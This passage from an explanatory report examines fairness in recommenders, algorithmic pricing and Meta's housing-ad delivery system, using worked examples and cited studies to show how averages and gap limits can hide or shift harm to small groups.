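| Training | Niche | Popular | Short history | Long history | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.212 | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
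| Weighted by rarity of item | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.218 |
| Group DRO on taste | 0.216 | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Group DRO on history | 0.224 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Tail mean | 0.228 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

Strangely, group DRO helped niche shoppers more when it used the history groups than when it used the taste groups that identified them. A team that chose labels to match the shoppers it wanted to protect would have chosen the less effective ones. The tail mean, which did poorly on the Waterbirds photographs, did best here, perhaps because no single label identifies the shoppers the model serves badly. Everyone gained under the tail mean, but the popular group gained more, so the gap between niche and popular tastes widened slightly, from 0.026 to 0.030. A tight limit on the gap would have ruled out this result.

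Training for the worst-served users raised the average as well. This can happen because ordinary training minimises the average *loss* on past data, whereas the table shows a ranking score on hidden choices, and the best method for one may not be the best for the other. Acharya and colleagues also tuned the size of the tail to get the highest overall score on validation data, which favours settings that don't lower the mean. These are offline results, so they don't show whether shoppers would buy more or stay longer.

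Very small groups remain difficult. When the roughly 95 shoppers with the longest histories were treated as a separate group, their score was 0.088 under ordinary training, 0.064 under group DRO and 0.152 under streaming DRO. The drop under group DRO wasn't statistically significant, but the contrast fits Wen and colleagues' point about noisy losses.

Roger Zhe Li weighted individual users instead of groups, giving more weight to people unlike the mainstream. He found that the accuracy of a person's recommendations identified these people better than other measures did. Another of his methods adds the text of users' reviews, which gives the model more information about people with unusual purchases. He reports better recommendations for people outside the mainstream, with no loss of quality for the rest.

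None of this training fixes the problem of the two job adverts, because the predictions there were already right. Hsu and colleagues instead search for a single set of weights that does well on both total benefit and equality between groups. In tests with simulated preferences on four data sets, their method found more equal outcomes than random search or a search for the highest total benefit. On the hardest data set, its average benefit was slightly lower than that of random search. Two groups who want different things can still only get a compromise, because the same weights apply to everyone.

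### When fairness to creators costs users

Platforms also face pressure to be fair to the people who make the items, but this can disadvantage the users a platform knows least about. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, NeurIPS 2024) examines how guaranteeing every item a minimum benefit affects the worst-off user.

If half the users prefer one item and half prefer another, the guarantee makes no user worse off, because giving everyone their favourite already satisfies it. If everyone prefers the same item, someone has to get the other one. Giving it to a newcomer appears to reduce satisfaction the least, because the platform has no data on newcomers and assumes they have average tastes. When some people love an item and others hate it, the average suggests mild indifference. The newcomer therefore gets items that others don't want.

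In their worst-case model, not knowing the newcomers' tastes reduces the worst-off user's benefit by at most half if there is no guarantee. Under the strictest guarantee, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Maximising the worst-off user's benefit doesn't help, because the system still relies on the same wrong estimates.

The harm was milder in real data. Greenwood and colleagues built a prototype that recommended computer science papers to authors, and the worst-off reader lost fairly little until the guarantee reached about 90 per cent of the strictest possible level. The loss was larger among readers with similar interests. The guarantee did not make newcomers worse off on average, but only because their recommendations were already so poor.

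Whether a system looks fair to creators can also depend on how the analyst takes the average. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, show that two common measures can give opposite verdicts. In an example like theirs, a frequent user and a casual user each want four items, made by "blue" and "orange" creators:

| | Ranks of blue items | Ranks of orange items |
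|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Casual user | 5, 6, 7 | 8 |
| Average over all items | 4.75 | 4.25 |

Both users see every blue item above every orange one, yet orange items have the better average rank overall. This happens because the system ranks wanted items higher for the frequent user, who wants mostly orange ones. Averaging over items therefore mixes how the system treats creators with how well it serves different users. Prost and colleagues found the same conflict in a real recommender.

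### Instagram: harm per view and harm per user

The choice of what to average over also matters for harm to users. Meta, which owns Instagram, publishes a measure called *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05 to 0.06 per cent of views on Instagram, or five to six views in every 10,000.

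Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who later returned as a consultant to Instagram, worked on a 2021 survey that asked users what had happened to them in the past seven days. He told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in a week.

A tiny share of views can reach a large share of people. Suppose each user views 500 posts a week, and each view independently has a 0.05 per cent chance of breaking the rules. The share of users who meet at least one such post is

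$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{500} \approx 0.22$$

If 0.05 per cent of views are of harmful posts and each user views 500 posts a week, about 22 per cent of users would see at least one harmful post in a given week, assuming views are independent. But views aren't independent, because a feed shows people more of what they have looked at before. With the same 0.05 per cent, the share of users affected could be as low as 0.05 per cent, if a few people saw nothing else, or as high as 25 per cent, if nobody saw more than one such post, so it can't be worked out from prevalence alone.

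Prevalence can also fall without anyone being safer. If people go from viewing 500 posts a week to 1,000, and the extra posts are all harmless, the percentage of views that are of harmful posts halves, but just as many people see one. A feed that keeps people scrolling for longer could therefore look safer by this measure.

According to the complaint a group of US states filed against Meta in 2023, about 28 per cent of users in Bejar's survey had witnessed bullying in the past week, and about 8 per cent had been bullied themselves. The first figure is only slightly higher than the published prevalence could produce if each user viewed 500 posts a week, so it doesn't show that the prevalence was wrong. Some people view far more than 500 posts, and users may call something bullying that Meta's rules allow. The figure for sexual advances is harder to compare, since many advances arrive in private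 messages, which a percentage of post views doesn't cover.

Meta replied that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, and that it acts on both. It said the surveys had led to features such as warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment. The two measures do differ, which is also a reason not to judge teenagers' safety by prevalence alone.

A court filing made public in early 2026 included testimony about the same survey from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. About 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had reported seeing unwanted nudity or sexual images, and about 8 per cent had reported seeing someone harm themselves or threaten to. Mosseri called self-reported surveys notoriously problematic and said that most of the explicit images came through private messages. People do misremember when things happened, and those who answer a survey may differ from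 those who don't. But the 19 per cent figure would have to be many times too high for the number of teenagers affected to be negligible.

In another filing, unsealed in November 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite an internal audit from 2022. They say it found that Instagram's feature for suggesting accounts to follow had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day.

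In an internal Meta study that Reuters reported in October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and examined what Instagram had shown them. Content related to eating disorders, such as posts that judged people's bodies, made up 10.5 per cent of what Instagram showed the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, and 3.3 per cent of what it showed the others. The average over all the teenagers works out at 4.7 per cent, less than half the vulnerable group's share. The researchers couldn't establish whether the posts made those teenagers feel worse or whether the teenagers had looked for such posts because they already felt bad. In either case, a recommender that learns from what people look at would show them more of these posts.

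## Algorithmic pricing: average gains and the customers who pay more or are left out

Pricing software usually looks for the prices that bring in the most revenue or profit. Both are sums over customers, so they hide small groups as a mean does. Suppose 90 customers value a product at 10, ten value it at 4, and it costs nothing to make. If the seller has to charge everyone the same, a price of 10 maximizes revenue. The 90 buy, revenue is 900, and the ten go without. A price of 4 would let the ten buy but cut revenue to 400.

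With personal prices, the seller charges the 90 customers 10 and the other ten 4. Everyone gets the product and revenue rises to 940, but no customer is better off. Economists measure a customer's gain as *consumer surplus*, the value of the product to that person minus the price, and it is zero for all 100 people under either scheme. Charging the ten 3 instead of 4 would give each of them a surplus of 1, and the seller would still earn 930.

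An equal-price rule therefore excludes the people it might be meant to protect. Relaxing the rule a little doesn't help. If the two prices could differ by at most 3, selling to both groups would mean charging 7 and 4, for a revenue of 670, so the seller would still prefer to charge 10 and not sell to the group of ten customers. Those customers get the product only if the allowed gap is above about 5.6.

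Whether personal prices help or hurt customers depends on the single price they replace, which depends on the mix of customers. If 30 people value the product at 10 and 70 value it at 4, the single price that brings in the most revenue is 4. Everyone buys, and the 30 each keep a surplus of 6. Personal prices would raise revenue from 400 to 580 by moving all of that surplus to the seller.

### Personal prices at a recruiting website

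*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes two experiments with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. The experiments focused on small firms, which typically had fewer than 50 employees and paid $99 a month.

In the first experiment, in 2015, the site showed each of 7,867 new firms one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. About 24 per cent of firms signed up at $99 and 11 per cent at $399. The firms had also filled in a form with details such as their location, the type of job and whether it came with medical benefits. Dubé and Misra used these details to estimate how each firm's chance of buying depended on the price.

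The site had been charging far too little for its own good. The best single price was $327, which would raise expected revenue per prospective customer from $25.09 to $39.01. Personal prices, which ran from $126 to $6,292, would raise it by another 19 per cent, to $46.57. (Serving an extra customer costs the site almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit.)

The second experiment tested this on new firms, with personal prices capped at $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 with a single price of $99, $37.79 with a single price of $249, and $41.59 with personal prices. The difference between personal prices and the single $249 price fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

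The demand model implies that moving from $327 to uncapped personal prices would reduce customers' average surplus by 25 per cent, from $95.22 to $71.41, even though 63 per cent of the firms would see a price below $327. In most of the earlier cases, the average rose and hid a minority's losses. Here the minority's losses are large enough to lower the average, although most customers gain. The firms facing higher prices tended to be larger, with about 20 employees compared with ten.

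Dubé and Misra also averaged the surplus in ways that give more weight to customers who have little of it. These correspond to the alpha-fair objectives from mobile networks, with surplus in place of data rate:

| Average used | Matching α | Personal prices instead of $327 | Capped personal prices instead of $327 | Capped personal prices instead of $249 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | −25% | −2% | −11% |
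| Geometric mean | 1 | +1% | +17% | −1% |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | +39% | +49% | +15% |

An analyst with a modest dislike of inequality would already prefer personal prices to charging everyone $327. But about a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment, so the 25 per cent loss relies on guesses about untested prices. With the cap, the loss nearly disappears and the site still earns 8 per cent more than it would by charging everyone $327.

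The choice of baseline matters more, because every personal price in the model was above the original $99, so no firm would have paid less than before. The median was $277, so at least half the firms would have paid more than $249, the single price ZipRecruiter adopted after the first experiment. Dubé and Misra chose $327 as the baseline because a company that learned its demand would eventually charge about that much. That is reasonable, but a customer comparing this month's bill with last month's would be using a different baseline.

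These losses are also easier to accept when they fall on bigger firms. A high willingness to pay can come from need as well as wealth, as when someone books a flight to a funeral.

Restricting the seller's data isn't a reliable remedy. Dubé and Misra reran the pricing while withholding different combinations of the firms' answers, and in several cases customers as a whole did even worse than when the seller used all of them. With less data, the seller can end up grouping some customers with others who would pay more, and charging them a higher price as a result.

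### Mortgages: more accurate predictions, unequal gains

Lenders, by contrast, vary prices because some borrowers are more likely to default. Suppose an old model assigns all 100 borrowers a 10 per cent risk of default. A more accurate model assigns 6 per cent to 80 of them and 26 per cent to the other 20. The average is still 10 per cent, but those 20 borrowers now face more expensive loans. If ten of the 100 belong to a minority group, and six of those ten are among the 20, then 60 per cent of the minority face higher prices, compared with about 16 per cent of everyone else.

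In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in US mortgage data. They predicted defaults with traditional statistical models and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. When the researchers used the predictions in a simple model of a competitive credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

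They separate two possible causes. One is *flexibility*. Risk climbs steeply at the lowest incomes, but a traditional model might assume that each drop in income adds the same amount of risk. A flexible model captures the steep climb, which raises prices for low earners of every race. If a minority group has a larger share of low earners, a larger share of its members will pay more.

The other is *triangulation*. Lenders can't use race, but a flexible model may infer it from a combination of permitted details. If a group defaults more often for reasons missing from the data, the model's predictions can then lead lenders to charge its members more for belonging to the group, including those whose own finances are sound.

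Fuster and colleagues tell the two apart by adding race to a traditional model and checking how far its predictions move towards the new model's. In the example, adding the group label to the old model would produce risks of 18 per cent for the minority and about 9 per cent for everyone else. It couldn't produce the split between 6 and 26 per cent, because both groups contain borrowers at each level. The researchers attribute the wider rate differences mainly to flexibility, so stricter controls on proxies for race would leave most of the effect in place. Going back to the old model would narrow the gap, but safer borrowers, including the four low-risk members of the minority, would again pay for the riskier ones.

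### Fares by neighbourhood

Outsiders studying prices often have much less data than the individual loan records Fuster and colleagues used. Pandey and Caliskan (2021), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, used about 100 million trips from anonymised records that Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to publish. They matched the trips to census data and found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty and younger residents.

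Records like these describe places, so they can't show who paid what. Suppose group X makes up 70 per cent of riders in one neighbourhood and 30 per cent in another, and the average fares per mile are $2.70 and $2.30. Charging X riders $3 and everyone else $2 would produce these averages. So would charging everyone within each neighbourhood the same rate, with a higher rate in the first perhaps because fewer drivers wait there. The averages would also be the same if X riders in the first neighbourhood paid less than their neighbours, at $2.60 compared with about $2.93.

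The riders also may not live in the neighbourhoods where their trips start. A fare from a poor neighbourhood with a stadium, for example, may be paid by a visitor. These explanations don't make the pattern harmless, because people who live where fares are high have to pay them whatever the cause. But a shortage of drivers needs a different remedy from software that has learned to charge one group more.

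### What a rule could make equal

A regulator who wanted fair prices would have to decide what to equalise across groups. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, consider four options: the price, access (the share of each group that buys), the average surplus, and the average valuation among people who don't buy. The last is meant to ensure that non-buyers in one group don't value the product more, on average, than non-buyers in another.

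These conflict even in a simple case. Suppose the 90 customers have valuations spread evenly from 0 to 10, the other ten have valuations spread evenly from 0 to 4, and production again costs nothing. Without constraints, the seller charges the larger group 5 and the smaller group 2, and half of each group buys. Access is then equal, but prices aren't, and the average surplus is 1.25 in the larger group and 0.50 in the smaller. If both groups paid 2, access would be unequal, because 80 per cent of the larger group would buy and 50 per cent of the smaller.

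The table shows the seller's most profitable response to each rule. The last column shows social welfare, which *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) measures as the seller's profit plus customers' surplus.

| Rule | Price for the 90 | Price for the ten | Buyers among the ten | Profit | Profit plus surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or equal access | 5.00 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 235.0 | 352.5 |
| Price gap of at most 2 | 4.78 | 2.78 | 3.0 | 233.0 | 357.4 |
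| Price gap of at most 1 | 4.57 | 3.57 | 1.1 | 227.2 | 360.3 |
| Equal price | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 225.0 | 337.5 |
| Equal average surplus | 5.18 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 232.0 | 347.9 |
| Equal valuation among non-buyers | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 216.0 | 378.0 |
| Average surplus of at least 1.16 in each group | 5.00 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 232.3 | 356.4 |

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei found that when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as it does here, a mild limit on the price gap raises total welfare but a strict one can lower it. The table shows the same pattern. As the limit tightens from 3 to 1, the 90 pay less, more of them buy, and total welfare rises. Somewhere below 1, the seller earns more by giving up the smaller group and charging 5 again, and total welfare falls below where it started.

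But the ten lose more as the rule tightens. Their combined surplus is 5.0 with no rule, 1.9 with a limit of 2 and 0.2 with a limit of 1, because the seller narrows the price gap partly by raising the lower price. A regulator judging by total welfare would count the mild limit as a success. The strict rule is levelling down, because the ten lose access while the 90 pay the same as before. Equalising the valuations of non-buyers gives the highest total welfare, but nobody in the smaller group buys.

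The ten do well only under the surplus rules. Equalizing average surplus cuts their price to 0.95 but also raises the price for the 90, which helps nobody. A surplus floor at the same level gives the ten the same result without changing the price for the 90, much as a minimum score did for the 100 users at the start.

All of this assumes that the seller knows how each group responds to prices. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) instead has the seller learn demand while selling, under a limit on gaps in price or access between groups. *Learning Fair Demand Models* adds that data quality often differs between groups, so one could also apply a fairness rule to errors in the demand estimates before setting prices. Surplus is especially hard for a regulator to measure because it depends on what people would have been willing to pay, which sales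 records don't show.

### Grocery prices that varied at random

Prices can vary between individual customers without varying by group. In September 2025, shoppers working with researchers filled identical baskets at the same time on Instacart, a US grocery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 people took part in five tests, covering two Target and three Safeway stores, and that 193 of them supplied screenshots complete enough to analyse.

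About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. On those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and at most 23 per cent above it. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8 per cent of shoppers saw the lowest total, $114.34, while others saw $119.85 or $123.93. At a Target in Saint Paul, a quarter of shoppers saw $81.24 and 5 per cent saw $86.78.

The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data, although the sample was only 193 shoppers and wasn't nationally representative, so the comparison could have missed a small gap between groups. The price tests would have passed an audit by demographic group, and group DRO with the same labels would have had no gap to correct. A tail metric on what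 each person paid would still have identified the 5 per cent in Saint Paul.

How much the tests cost any one shopper depends on whether the same people kept getting the high prices. Groundwork Collaborative applied the average variation in basket totals, about 7 per cent, to a year's groceries for a household of four and estimated a swing of about $1,200. This is roughly the difference between a household that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart reassigned prices at random for each trip, most of the difference would even out over a year. The researchers compared shoppers at only one moment, so they couldn't tell whether the same people kept getting the high prices.

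Instacart had described the price changes for any one shopper as negligible, and said its pricing software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. Both claims could be true on average. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was ending the programme. According to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*, Instacart promised that families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Discounts may still differ between shoppers, since Instacart had told the researchers that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide who gets them.

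### Disclosure rules in New York and Washington

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. Most businesses that use algorithms and personal data to set prices must now put a notice near the price that reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect*, 2025). A court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*).

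The law would not cover much of what this section describes. It exempts regulated financial firms, including mortgage lenders, and some ride-hailing fares that depend on the trip's location. The text published by the New York State Senate covers only algorithms that use personal data, so Instacart's tests would fall outside it if the prices really were random. Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't show shoppers which data the seller used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. In the opening example, the ten people paying 4 and the 90 paying 10 would all see the same notice. A New York State Senate bill would amend the same section to prohibit "surveillance pricing" altogether. Depending on how sellers responded, a ban could have the same effect as the equal-price rule in the opening example.

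The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began looking into these practices in 2024, when it ordered eight companies to explain their pricing services. On 19 August 2026 it proposed a policy under which a business may break the law if it doesn't make clear that a price is personalised, why, and what data went into it (Morgan Lewis, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment*, 2026). These disclosures would tell customers more than New York's notice does. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* quotes the agency's concession that Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised prices in all circumstances.

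Disclosure to one customer doesn't show what others paid. Finding that out requires collecting prices from many customers, as the Instacart volunteers did with their screenshots. On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine large airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a study of personalised pricing and pay. Ride-sharing companies know which passenger paid each fare, the detail missing from Chicago's public records.

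## Housing advertisements at Meta: a fairness constraint in a deployed system

The fairness rules for prices were mostly studied by calculating how a seller would respond, but Meta had to put a similar rule into a live system. Since 2023, it has had to limit the difference in makeup between the group of people who could see a housing ad on Facebook or Instagram and the group who do see it.

### How an auction picks the audience

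An advertiser sets a budget and describes an audience, such as all adults in a region. Whenever someone in that audience is about to reach an ad slot, Meta runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the ad with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}$$

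The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action such as a click, and the estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this person is to take it. Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click on an ad for a flat, and the model predicts that men have a 3 per cent chance of clicking and women 2 per cent. Ignoring ad quality, showing the ad is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If rival ads are worth 2.5 cents, the flat ad wins every slot shown to a man and none shown to a woman. The 2 per cent of women who would have clicked never see the ad, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

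The same thing can happen when the predictions are equal. If both sexes have a 3 per cent chance of clicking, but other advertisers pay more to reach women and so rival ads shown to women are worth 3.5 cents, the flat ad again reaches only men. A bid of $1.50 would win the slots for both sexes. In each case the auction maximises total value by giving every slot to the most valuable ad, and that total doesn't depend on which users missed which ads.

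### Same budget, same target, different audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested for both effects by buying ads on Facebook. To isolate the effect of price, they ran the same ad at different daily budgets, from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55 per cent male at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent male at the highest.

They then held the budget and target audience fixed and changed the ad. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 per cent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 per cent female. The picture had the largest effect. In one test, they made stereotypically male and female pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the target was all US adults, the audience was still 58 per cent men for the male pictures and 44 per cent for the female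 ones. Users couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself.

Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They built an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so that Facebook's report on where people saw the ad also indicated their race. For housing ads, they repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case people in one place preferred a certain kind of home.

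Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. These ads ran at the same time with the same budgets and targeting, so they faced the same competition. Housing ads showed little skew by sex, but the Black share of the audience ranged from about 51 per cent for cheap houses to about 73 per cent for luxury rentals. Ali and colleagues ran only a small set of ads and don't claim that their results hold for all housing ads.

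Removing sensitive inputs doesn't fix this. Meta says it has removed protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads, but acknowledges that competition and differences in people's interests can still skew delivery.

### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled within a week. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice case summary *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta also withdrew a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

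Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe Meta's design. For each ad, the system compares two sets of shares. The *eligible ratio* $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the ads that people in the target audience saw over the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio* $d_g$ is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. Meta calls the gap between them "variance", though it isn't the variance of statistics:

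$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

If the eligible audience is half men and half women and men account for 60 per cent of the ad's views, the gap is 10 per cent, because moving a tenth of all the views from men to women would close it.

This measure adds up the gaps for all groups, so it can miss the exclusion of a small one. If Black users make up 4 per cent of the eligible audience and none of them sees the ad, the gap can be as low as 4 per cent, which is within even the stricter of the settlement's two limits.

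The system measures the gap repeatedly while the ad runs. At each auction, a controller trained by reinforcement learning receives a list of numbers summarising the user's behaviour and information on which groups the ad has under-served so far. It then adjusts the ad's bid for this user or leaves it unchanged. The controller never receives the user's sex or race, though it can learn which kinds of user tend to close the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) remarks that if this works, the effect is the same as using those attributes directly.

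Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It keeps no record of race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes using US census figures. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a postcode contains three in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents but one in every 10,000 of its white residents. Someone with that surname and postcode is then three times as likely to be Black as white, which gives a 75 per cent probability of being Black.

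Meta makes these estimates in batches. It collects the surnames and postcodes of a group of people who saw the ad, uses them to estimate a total for each race, adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal little about any one person, and clears the batch. Only the noisy totals go into the ad's running count. This protects privacy but makes the count less accurate, because of the noise and because some people's surnames and postcodes suggest the wrong race.

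### Constrained optimisation with a multiplier

The standard way to build a limit like this into an objective is to add a penalty for breaking it. Suppose an ad's budget covers 80 views, and its eligible audience is 100 men and 100 women. The men's chances of clicking are spread evenly from 0 to 10 per cent and the women's from 0 to 6 per cent. The system would get the most clicks by showing the ad to everyone whose chance is above 4.5 per cent, which means 55 men and 25 women.

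A 10 per cent limit on the gap allows at most 48 men and 32 women, a difference of 16. With $n_M$ and $n_W$ for the numbers of men and women who see the ad, the system maximises

$$\text{expected clicks} - \lambda\,(n_M - n_W - 16)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the penalty for imbalance. The system now subtracts $\lambda$ from the value of showing the ad to a man and adds $\lambda$ to the value of showing it to a woman, which has the same effect as if men were slightly less likely to click and women slightly more likely.

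The right price takes some searching. The system starts at zero, measures the difference, and raises $\lambda$ in proportion to any excess over 16 (or lowers it, though never below zero, if there is room to spare). If $\lambda$ rises by 0.02 percentage points for each excess view, the search goes like this:

| Step | λ (percentage points) | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55 | 25 | 30 |
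| 2 | 0.28 | 51.5 | 28.5 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 49.75 | 30.25 | 19.5 |
| Final | 0.56 | 48 | 32 | 16 |

Expected clicks fall by less than 1 per cent, from 5.30 to 5.26, because the men who drop out are only slightly more likely to click than the women who replace them. Even an equal split would reduce expected clicks by only about 3 per cent.

VRS also measures a gap and adjusts bids to reduce it. Its "VRS multiplier", however, is a different kind of multiplier, which scales the bid for one user. More importantly, the controller maximises a different quantity. Timmaraju and colleagues' reward is the number of views by under-served groups minus the number by over-served ones, with no term for clicks or cost. If women are under-served and 60 men and 40 women see the ad, the reward is −20. It rises to zero if 20 more women see the ad or if 20 fewer men do.

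### Targets and the reviewer's figures

The settlement didn't require every ad to stay within the limits. It set the share of housing ads that must do so, known as *coverage*. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024, in per cent of ads:

| Gap | Target, ads with at least 300 views | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
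| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

The outside reviewer is Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse also verified compliance in the four earlier reporting periods, going back to January 2023.

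*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reviewer, Guidehouse, could see little. Guidehouse recalculated the gaps from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures as Meta. But it ran no ads of its own and received no information on costs.

Like a percentile, coverage ignores how large the gap is in the ads that miss the limit. Those ads could also be the biggest ones. Imana and colleagues illustrate this with 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. A target of 81 per cent lets 19 per cent of ads miss the limit. Those ads would account for 19 per cent of views if they were a random selection, but 79 per cent if they were the largest. The researchers show only that the targets would have allowed this, not that Meta did it.

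The targets also measure views rather than people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, its views are balanced between men and women.

### What the system did to reach and cost

Imana and colleagues also tested VRS from outside by buying the same ad twice and labelling one copy as housing, which turns VRS on. They couldn't use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to label those, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran 36 pairs for 24 hours, spending $20 on each ad.

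The system reduced the racial gap. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the gap was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In 15 of them, it fell below 5 per cent. The gap by sex was usually below 5 per cent even without the system. These figures probably overstate the system's effect somewhat, because the researchers had no access to the true eligible ratios and estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads.

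But the ads with VRS reached about 10 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost about 12 per cent more. The hair product ad normally reached mostly Black users and women. In four of six comparisons, VRS reduced the number of people the ad reached in both groups. The earlier example with 80 views had no such loss because the number of views was fixed. A real advertiser has a fixed budget, which runs out sooner if the system bids more for people who are expensive to reach.

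The loss was avoidable. The researchers split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single VRS campaign. In the vast majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more people in every group. Housing advertisers can't split their budgets this way because Meta doesn't let them target by sex or race, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes.

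Meta extended VRS to job and credit ads in October 2023, as Austin reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. No settlement set targets for these ads, and VRS seems to have a weaker effect on them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its viewers were Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent with no label.

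### Levelling down and minimum standards

Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also objects that Meta can meet its targets by levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group instead of improving them for the other. Re-ranking came close to doing this with some shopping recommendations. Suppose a service works for 90 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another, and a rule limits the gap to 5 percentage points. Cutting the first group's figure to 75 per cent satisfies the rule without helping anyone. If the groups are the same size, the average falls from 80 to 72.5 per cent.

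Raising the second group to 85 per cent would satisfy the same rule. A system that maximises the average under the limit would do this where possible, so it levels down only when the second group's figure is hard to raise. That is often the case, for example when the company has little data on that group. A reward that depends only on the gap, like the VRS reward, is the same for both solutions.

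Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that much of the field has slipped into what they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Researchers measure fairness only by how performance is distributed between groups, so they can correct only that distribution, even though the purpose was to improve outcomes for disadvantaged people. The three don't rule out levelling down, but find that the field doesn't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. They propose starting from the harm people suffer.

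This points towards a minimum standard for each group, like the surplus floor in the pricing example. With a minimum of 75 per cent, the company has to improve the service for the second group or admit that it can't meet the standard. Imana and colleagues suggest a related rule for ads, that VRS shouldn't reduce an ad's total views.

There are good arguments for gap limits. A minimum of 75 per cent would allow one group to have 99 per cent and the other 75, and discrimination law covers unequal treatment as well as poor service. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and a company will argue for one it already meets.

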